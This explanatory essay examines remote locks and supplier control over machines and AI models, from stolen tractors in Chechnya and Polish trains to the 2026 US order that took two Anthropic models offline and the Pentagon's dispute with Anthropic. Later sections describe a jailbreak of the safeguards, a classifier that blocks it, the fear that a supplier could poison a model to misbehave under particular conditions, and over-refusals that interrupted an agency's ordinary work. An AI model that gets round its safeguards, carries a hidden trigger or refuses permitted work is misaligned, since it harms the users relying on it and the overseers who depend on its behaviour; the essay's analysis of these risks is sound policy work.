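Russian forces captured the southern Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022. Soldiers took 27 combines, tractors and planters worth about $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the city, according to DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022). Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, published by CNN, reports that the machines were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not use them because someone had locked them remotely. GPS tracking showed that the machines had gone to Grozny and a nearby village, according to DW.

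The Washington Times (2022) says the dealership powered the machines down, while DW says only that someone activated their anti-theft devices. CNN's account relies heavily on one Ukrainian businessman, but the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machinery was also stolen, confirmed that the machines had a remote lock and that it was on.

The dealership wanted its stolen machines locked, so the lock served its interests. But locking the machines did not bring them back, and thieves can still strip a locked tractor for parts. A farmer who buys a machine with the same kind of lock is in a weaker position than the dealership, because someone else may decide when to lock it.

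### Polish trains that would not restart

Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia in Poland, hired SPS, an independent workshop, to service four of its Impuls trains. SPS finished the work in 2022 but could not start the trains. Rollingstock World reported that SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million zloty (about €500,000), and that the railway sent trains back to their manufacturer, Newag, which fixed the fault for an extra payment.

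At one point the railway's six longest trains were out of service. The railway cut its timetable, and passengers travelled in shorter, overcrowded trains, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but its 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one. Someone at SPS then typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

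The researchers needed two months to unlock the trains. They reported finding undocumented code that disabled a train under various conditions:

- It had not travelled at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes in over ten days, according to PC Gamer.
- Its GPS placed it at an independent repair centre or a competitor's rail yard, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* (DRM is software that restricts what buyers can do with a product).
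- Someone had replaced a part without authorisation, or the train had covered a million kilometres, according to RAILTARGET.

404 Media gives the idle period as 21 days. The researchers examined several trains whose software differed, which may explain the discrepancy. Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers, told the Polish news site Onet that someone had apparently assumed a stationary train must be in for servicing, Notes from Poland (2023) reported. But a train may stand idle for other reasons, and the researchers said the timer had produced false positives.

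If the researchers are right, the trains could lock without anyone sending a command, because the lock was already in their software. According to Railway Supply, the researchers also found a device with a mobile modem in one depot, and the on-board computer sent it the train's lock status. That suggests someone could check for locked trains from a distance, but it doesn't establish that anyone could lock or unlock them that way.

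An undocumented combination of buttons in the driver's cab could also quickly unlock some trains. A software update removed this feature after the media reported that SPS had got the trains running. Train operators later disclosed that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes, according to Calendify's *We've not been trained for this*, the abstract of a later talk by the researchers.

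Newag denied disabling the trains. It demanded that the railway withdraw the repaired ones, saying that hackers had tampered with them and they might be unsafe, a claim that 404 Media said it could not substantiate. Rollingstock World reported that Newag also sued SPS and Dragon Sector for €1.37 million, alleging defamation and copyright infringement, and that SPS prepared a counterclaim. It also reported that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors took up the case.

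Dragon Sector was working for SPS, which had a penalty to contest, and code in a controller does not by itself prove who wrote it or why. But the researchers read the code directly, and other railways reported similar failures. It is also hard to see why a safety system would need the locations of competitors' workshops.

### A Chinese bus in a Norwegian mine

In the summer of 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates and the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that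 controls its bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable.

The engineers did not report finding a deliberate lock. Thubron noted in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter did not claim to have evidence that Yutong had ever tried to control a bus. The cameras had no internet connection, and nobody could drive the bus remotely. Since Ruter compared a new bus with an older one, the test can't show whether Chinese buses are riskier than new European ones. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, pointed out that Western electric vehicles commonly receive remote updates too.

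Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not vehicle control. Yutong has also said that the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering. That would rule out driving the bus from afar, but not disabling it by cutting its power.

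Yutong's point about approval is more relevant. If the bus itself checks for the operator's consent before installing anything, Yutong can't update it alone. If consent is only a step in Yutong's procedures, the operator has to trust Yutong to follow it, and anyone who breaks into Yutong's systems could skip it.

British officials reached much the same view as Ruter. They found that remote shutdown was technically possible but saw no evidence that anyone had done it, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. They planned no ban on the roughly 700 Yutong electric buses in the country. A Danish review found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to China, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (November 2026). Movia still decided to tighten its security, according to Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte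 en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026).

Ruter had bought buses without knowing exactly how much access the manufacturer had to them. None had been locked, but Ruter now had to decide how much of that access to keep.

### Remote access to robot dogs

Robots can have the same problem. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote access service. The service became active once the robot was online, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. It let Unitree, or anyone else with the right digital key, take complete control of the robot, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

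ZME Science noted that the researchers did not say whether Unitree had intended this or designed the robot badly. The risk to an owner is similar either way, since a stolen key works as well as a legitimate one. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that owners could regain control by disabling the service themselves, as the public vulnerability listing advised. Owners had to hear about the problem before they could do this.

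Later that year Makris and Finisterre disclosed another flaw, which could let an attacker take over fleets of Unitree robots and stop their owners from installing new software. They had contacted the company in May, but it stopped replying in July, so they went public, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

### One stolen tractor or a whole fleet

Theft is a good reason to have a remote lock, because a machine that won't start is worth much less to a thief. The technology can also be gentler than cutting the engine. According to OKdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, General Motors says its OnStar service can prevent a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idling speed while leaving the brakes and steering working.

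Safety recalls are a better argument for an update channel than for a lock. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) point out in *ITS Norway mener* that remote updates let manufacturers fix faults quickly without calling vehicles into a workshop. Tjomsland helped carry out the bus test. A lock would help only if a fault, such as a battery likely to catch fire, made a vehicle too dangerous to drive.

The objection is that the same access may cover every machine a company has sold. About 19% of Norway's 12,603 registered buses (roughly 2,400) come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, in practice China, according to Bussmagasinet's *Norge* (2026). The road authority expects the share to reach about 60% by 2033 if the government does nothing. In *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper that draws on these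 figures, Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, warns that a digital attack on one supplier could disable a considerable part of the national fleet when the country might need buses to evacuate civilians or move troops.

The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack vehicles made by Chinese manufacturers. Yutong has a commercial reason not to disable its own buses. In 2025 it earned 21.11 billion yuan from buses abroad and 15.40 billion at home, according to EconoTimes. Disabling one foreign fleet could cost it much of its foreign revenue. That risk would probably matter less to a government at war, and it would not deter an intruder.

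Owners can have most of the protection against theft without giving anyone the power to stop a whole fleet. Thieves take a few machines at a time, so a manufacturer could limit how many it can lock in a day. A daily limit of 50 would have allowed all 27 machines stolen from Melitopol to be locked at once, but disabling 2,400 buses would take 48 days. Like the trading limits that Knight Capital never connected, this limit works only if software enforces it automatically. It must also be kept where an intruder with access to the lock can't change it.

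Updates are harder to limit this way, because a safety fix has to reach every vehicle. A company can test an update on a few buses first, which would catch a clumsy attack or a mistake, but not software written to fail later. Several of the Polish trains reportedly would no longer start after 21 November 2022, for no apparent reason. A short trial before that date would have found nothing wrong.

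### Guarding the switch

In August 2023 people used radio signals to disrupt much of Poland's rail network, and police detained suspects including one of their own officers, according to Notes from Poland. The signals imitated the railway's emergency stop command, which worked no matter who sent it. There is a case for leaving such a command open, as with the stop button on an escalator, because a driver who sees an obstacle should not have to find a password first, but this also lets vandals stop trains.

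Locking a vehicle against theft is less urgent and can require proper authorisation. The lock's security depends on everyone who holds a key and every company that handles the messages. During Ruter's investigation, experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that served Yutong and other customers. The provider has since fixed them, but a bus operator might not have known that the platform existed.

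Designers also have to decide what happens when the connection fails. A thief can defeat a lock that waits for a command by keeping the machine out of range, as Ruter's buses were in the mine. The machine could instead lock itself whenever it loses contact, but then a network failure could disable a fleet without an attack. Something similar may have stranded the robotaxis in Wuhan. Most vehicles are safer if they keep running without a connection, even though some thieves will get away.

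### Taking back some control

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the vehicle. Some Finnish operators have already cut their Yutong buses off from the network, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*. These operators lose remote diagnostics, and Johanna Wallin, transport director of the Helsinki region's public transport authority, warned that this could affect repairs under warranty. Security fixes also have to wait until someone installs them by hand.

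Disconnecting a vehicle may take more than removing its SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland write that, contrary to claims in the Norwegian debate, Ruter never demonstrated removing the card in its test, and that engineers had only suggested isolating the communications module. Signals can also reach a vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a manufacturer could hide an electronic SIM in a chip.

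Ruter prefers to keep the connection and control it locally. It found only one route between the outside world and the Yutong's critical functions, so it is developing firewalls for that route and a way to delay incoming updates for inspection. But the update process is proprietary and encrypted, so Ruter may be able to see that an update has arrived but not what it does. Holding back all updates during a crisis would still be useful. In normal times, Ruter needs staff who can decide which updates to let through, and the buses go without urgent fixes while staff review them. Ruter also expects local control to become harder as manufacturers integrate the systems in newer buses more closely.

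Shared keys would instead divide the authority between the manufacturer and the operator. The bus would accept an update or a lock command only if both had signed it, so neither could disable it alone and a thief would need to steal two keys. But either could hold up an urgent repair, and the manufacturer's key might be lost if the company went bankrupt. An independent engineer would also have to confirm that the bus's software checks both signatures, because the manufacturer writes it. Proposals for remotely disabling AI chips face the same problem.

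None of this would have helped the Polish railway much, because the trains already contained the lock when it bought them. A buyer can ask for a contract that requires the manufacturer to disclose every lock and hand over the codes to open it. But a dishonest manufacturer may leave something out, and the buyer has to keep the codes safe from thieves.

Norway's transport ministry also wants to spread the risk among suppliers, because different models tend to have different weaknesses and one attack is less likely to stop them all. Its proposed guidance would recommend that a substantial share of each county's buses come from countries that Norway cooperates with on security. The change would be slow in Oslo, where 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses are Chinese-made and another 76 are on order, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. The ministry could not estimate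 the extra cost and asked for help in a consultation that ran until 19 November 2026. NHO Transport (2025), the bus companies' trade association, had already warned the national security authority of large losses for operators and leasing companies.

An exception to Norway's zero-emission rules would let counties buy diesel buses if they can't find suitable electric ones at a reasonable price. The ministry's condition is that the diesel buses should also come from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, because the connected software in modern buses is vulnerable whatever fuel they use.

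## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

A hosted AI model runs only on computers that its developer owns or rents, so its users have nothing to disconnect, unlike a bus operator who can remove a modem to cut off the manufacturer's remote access. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withdrew two of them worldwide within five hours of receiving a government order. Some organisations regained one of the models on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and the public got the other model back the next day.

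Anthropic had released both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software.

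### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary.

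According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said in the same article that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

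A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

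Anthropic's engineers could have switched the models off at any point that afternoon. The company did so only after it received a written order restricting who could use them, with penalties for violations.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick restricted the export of the models but did not order Anthropic to shut them down. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. The restriction also covered people such as a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, and some of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

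The people using a model may also be several steps away from its developer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that requests may come from customers' internal tools or from agents. Anthropic may know which company holds the account but not who typed the question.

Anthropic could not safely have kept serving American companies either, since they employ foreigners. When Lutnick restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, he had to exempt their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

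An operator can limit a shutdown only by distinctions its system can detect. California could ban Waymo's robotaxis only from freeways because their software tracks which road they are on. Anthropic could tell its models apart, so it switched off two and left the others running. It could also tell organisations apart, which made the partial return of Mythos 5 possible. To cut off only foreign nationals, it would have needed proof of nationality from its users before the order arrived. Collecting that from everyone would be intrusive, and it might still miss customers who reach the model through another company's software.

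### The argument over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly made the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

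Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it bypassed the safeguards for a small range of behaviour but did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities generally. The company later reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

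Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that, on the day of the release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic's defence may therefore have been weaker than it hoped, even if it was right about Amazon's finding.

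Officials also had other worries. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter cited suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised these suspicions in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The reason for the stop determined what would justify a restart. Engineers can repair a safeguard, but a repair would not remove an unauthorised user or give the government more time.

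The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's finding would score low on the first factor. A common score would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on 12 June, although someone would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model. Knight Capital's engineers also had no such threshold for deciding whether to disconnect their router.

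### Export law and remote access

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second provision is an awkward basis for an order that applied to every foreigner in the world.

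More basically, it is unclear what Anthropic would be exporting, since a hosted model's weights never leave the servers. Mayer Brown noted that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not adequately cover it.

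The government could respond that a model's answers can transfer some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreigner that version. Copying a model through its answers is harder, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

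Rozenshtein also suggests that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattack tools. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, whereas Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

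On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his legal basis, his evidence and the criteria for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic had complied long before the letter or the lawsuit could produce an answer. An order of doubtful legality can still take a model offline the same evening if the company would rather obey than risk prosecution.

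Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a statute to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

### What users lost

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most users had a reasonable fallback. According to Anthropic's technical report on the new models, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 in areas where its safeguards blocked it from answering, and about as well as the more capable Mythos 5 elsewhere. Users who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore lost the newer model's better performance in those other areas.

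They had also had the model for only three days, and few organisations can reorganise their work around a new tool that quickly. Two British politicians complained that hospitals had lost access, but one of them, Al Carns, described the hospitals as piloting the model. The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence arguably lost more. The security experts who wrote to the government objected that it was taking the best models away from defenders while attackers' tools kept improving.

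Some customers may have had trouble without choosing Fable 5, because their software automatically switches to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for software set up this way and to check that no intermediary was still sending requests to the suspended models.

The withdrawal lasted 18 days. Customer contracts usually provide small refunds for short outages and a right to cancel for very long ones, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so an outage of this length fits neither term well. The law firm recommends requiring suppliers to warn of government action and to show that another model can take over. A company that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would need those terms much more than one that had tried it for three days.

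### The evidence for switching them back on

Mythos 5 came back first, for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government had approved the organisations that used it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Blocking individual requests is a far narrower measure than withdrawing the model, but the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

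The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried out both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict applied to the old safeguards too, it weakens the case for withdrawing Fable 5. But the public learned of the verdict from Anthropic, and Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

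The settlement included commitments from Anthropic as well as technical evidence. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited the company's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

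Nobody announced a way to check users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address foreign access, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Officials seem to have restricted foreigners more because that was the legal tool available than because foreign access was their main concern.

Kessler said companies now knew the government could limit a model's distribution if they did not cooperate before releasing it. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. It objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Holding a model back deprives people of something useful, but it does not interrupt work already built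 around it.

### Relying on a model in another country

Many European politicians focused less on the jailbreak than on how suddenly the service had gone offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). French politicians urged Europeans to back domestic developers such as Mistral. A European Commission spokesman said security measures should not discriminate against partners.

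Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI, so the order added to the case for an existing policy. Businesses drew a similar lesson. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a note quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

A model hosted in Europe would protect its users against an order from Washington, but a European government or the developer could still withdraw it. American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, so being in the developer's country did not protect them. A cheaper precaution is to keep another supplier's model ready and test it on real work, although two American suppliers might receive similar orders on the same day.

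Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thought the uncertainty gave open models a big advantage, because customers can download and run their own copies.

### If Anthropic had refused

The June order shows that a developer can withdraw a popular hosted model within hours and bring it back within weeks. The government, which had no switch of its own, sent Anthropic a letter. The company's staff then took the models offline, which included removing Fable 5 from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

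Had Anthropic refused, officials could have prosecuted the company, but a prosecution takes far longer than an evening. They might also have asked the cloud companies to cut off its access to their computers. That could work against a developer that rents its computers, provided the cloud companies cooperated, but it would probably also interrupt the developer's other models. A developer with its own data centres could hold out longer.

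A copied model would be harder still to stop. The security experts who wrote to the government estimated that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only months behind the best American ones. Once such a model matches Fable 5, a letter to its developer will not stop the copies already running on other people's computers.

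## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who could disable Claude

The two models that Anthropic took offline in June 2026 were running on computers it owned or rented. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had argued that the company might do something similar to the military's version of Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it couldn't, because that version ran inside government networks it had no way to enter.

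### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each target, and for the mass surveillance of Americans.

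That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency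 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on X a little over an hour later. He made it formal on 3 March.

Hegseth's post also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* that the formal designation covered only the contractors' defence work. Even so, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about working with it.

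### The fear of an operational veto

Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, also wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto", and that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He did not explain how Anthropic would do this technically.

Michael's evidence included two conversations. In one, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made officials wonder whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and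 Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The other conversation was at a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. The purpose of the call would have been to get permission under the contract, though a commander could reasonably object to waiting for it. If the Pentagon had gone ahead without permission, Anthropic could have complained or sued, but it could not have stopped the model.

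### Why Anthropic could not log in

Claude Gov ran on government networks, whereas a hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls. Anthropic handed over the trained model to the Pentagon or to a contractor such as the data company Palantir, which hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, alter the running model or shut it down, and the government did not dispute this by the time the court ruled.

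Michael had also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model's weights stay the same while it runs. Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour only by training a new model and persuading the customer to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing the answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

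Claude Gov also lacked some of the commercial model's safeguards. Software around commercial Claude can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. The equivalent in Claude Gov could only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had trouble with refused prompts in 2025 because it was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem.

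A letter to Anthropic like the one in June would not have removed Claude Gov from a military network, because only the Pentagon and its contractors could do that. Anthropic could not reach the models already deployed there, just as a manufacturer cannot remotely access buses that have no modem, but the military would still have to buy its next models from some supplier.

### What a supplier can still do

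A supplier without remote access still has several ways to influence a customer:

- It can stop providing new versions. The existing copy keeps working but falls behind newer models.
- It can withdraw support, leaving the customer to deal with problems like the CDC's refusals alone.
- It can decline to renew the contract. The weights may still be on the customer's computers, but the customer may no longer have the right to use them.
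- It can train a model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. This behaviour is in the weights, so it persists on a network that the supplier can't reach.

An unexpected refusal during an operation is more dangerous than the end of a contract. A customer can usually see the end of a contract coming and look for another supplier, but there may be no time to replace a model during an operation.

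The court filings dealt mainly with training and new versions of Claude. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version so that it followed the company's moral and political judgments.

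Neither court based its ruling on the possibility that Anthropic would withdraw support or refuse to renew. In February, Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Testing should catch a model that always refuses a particular kind of task, but it might miss one that misbehaves only under particular conditions, as the Polish trains did. The Pentagon's worry about poisoning was therefore technically reasonable, but it applied to every supplier of large AI models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the only factor unique to Anthropic was that officials said they did not trust it, largely because it had criticised them in public.

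### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

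Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that it was aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Part of her evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

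The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September. The case concerned a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation did not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber".

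The majority's point about training is sound, since training lets a supplier influence a model it can no longer access. The evidence that Anthropic had interfered with the military's work was weaker. The court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was probably the CDC episode, which did not involve Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

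Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, because the law uses it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading could cover many other suppliers, since training shapes the behaviour of every model of this kind.

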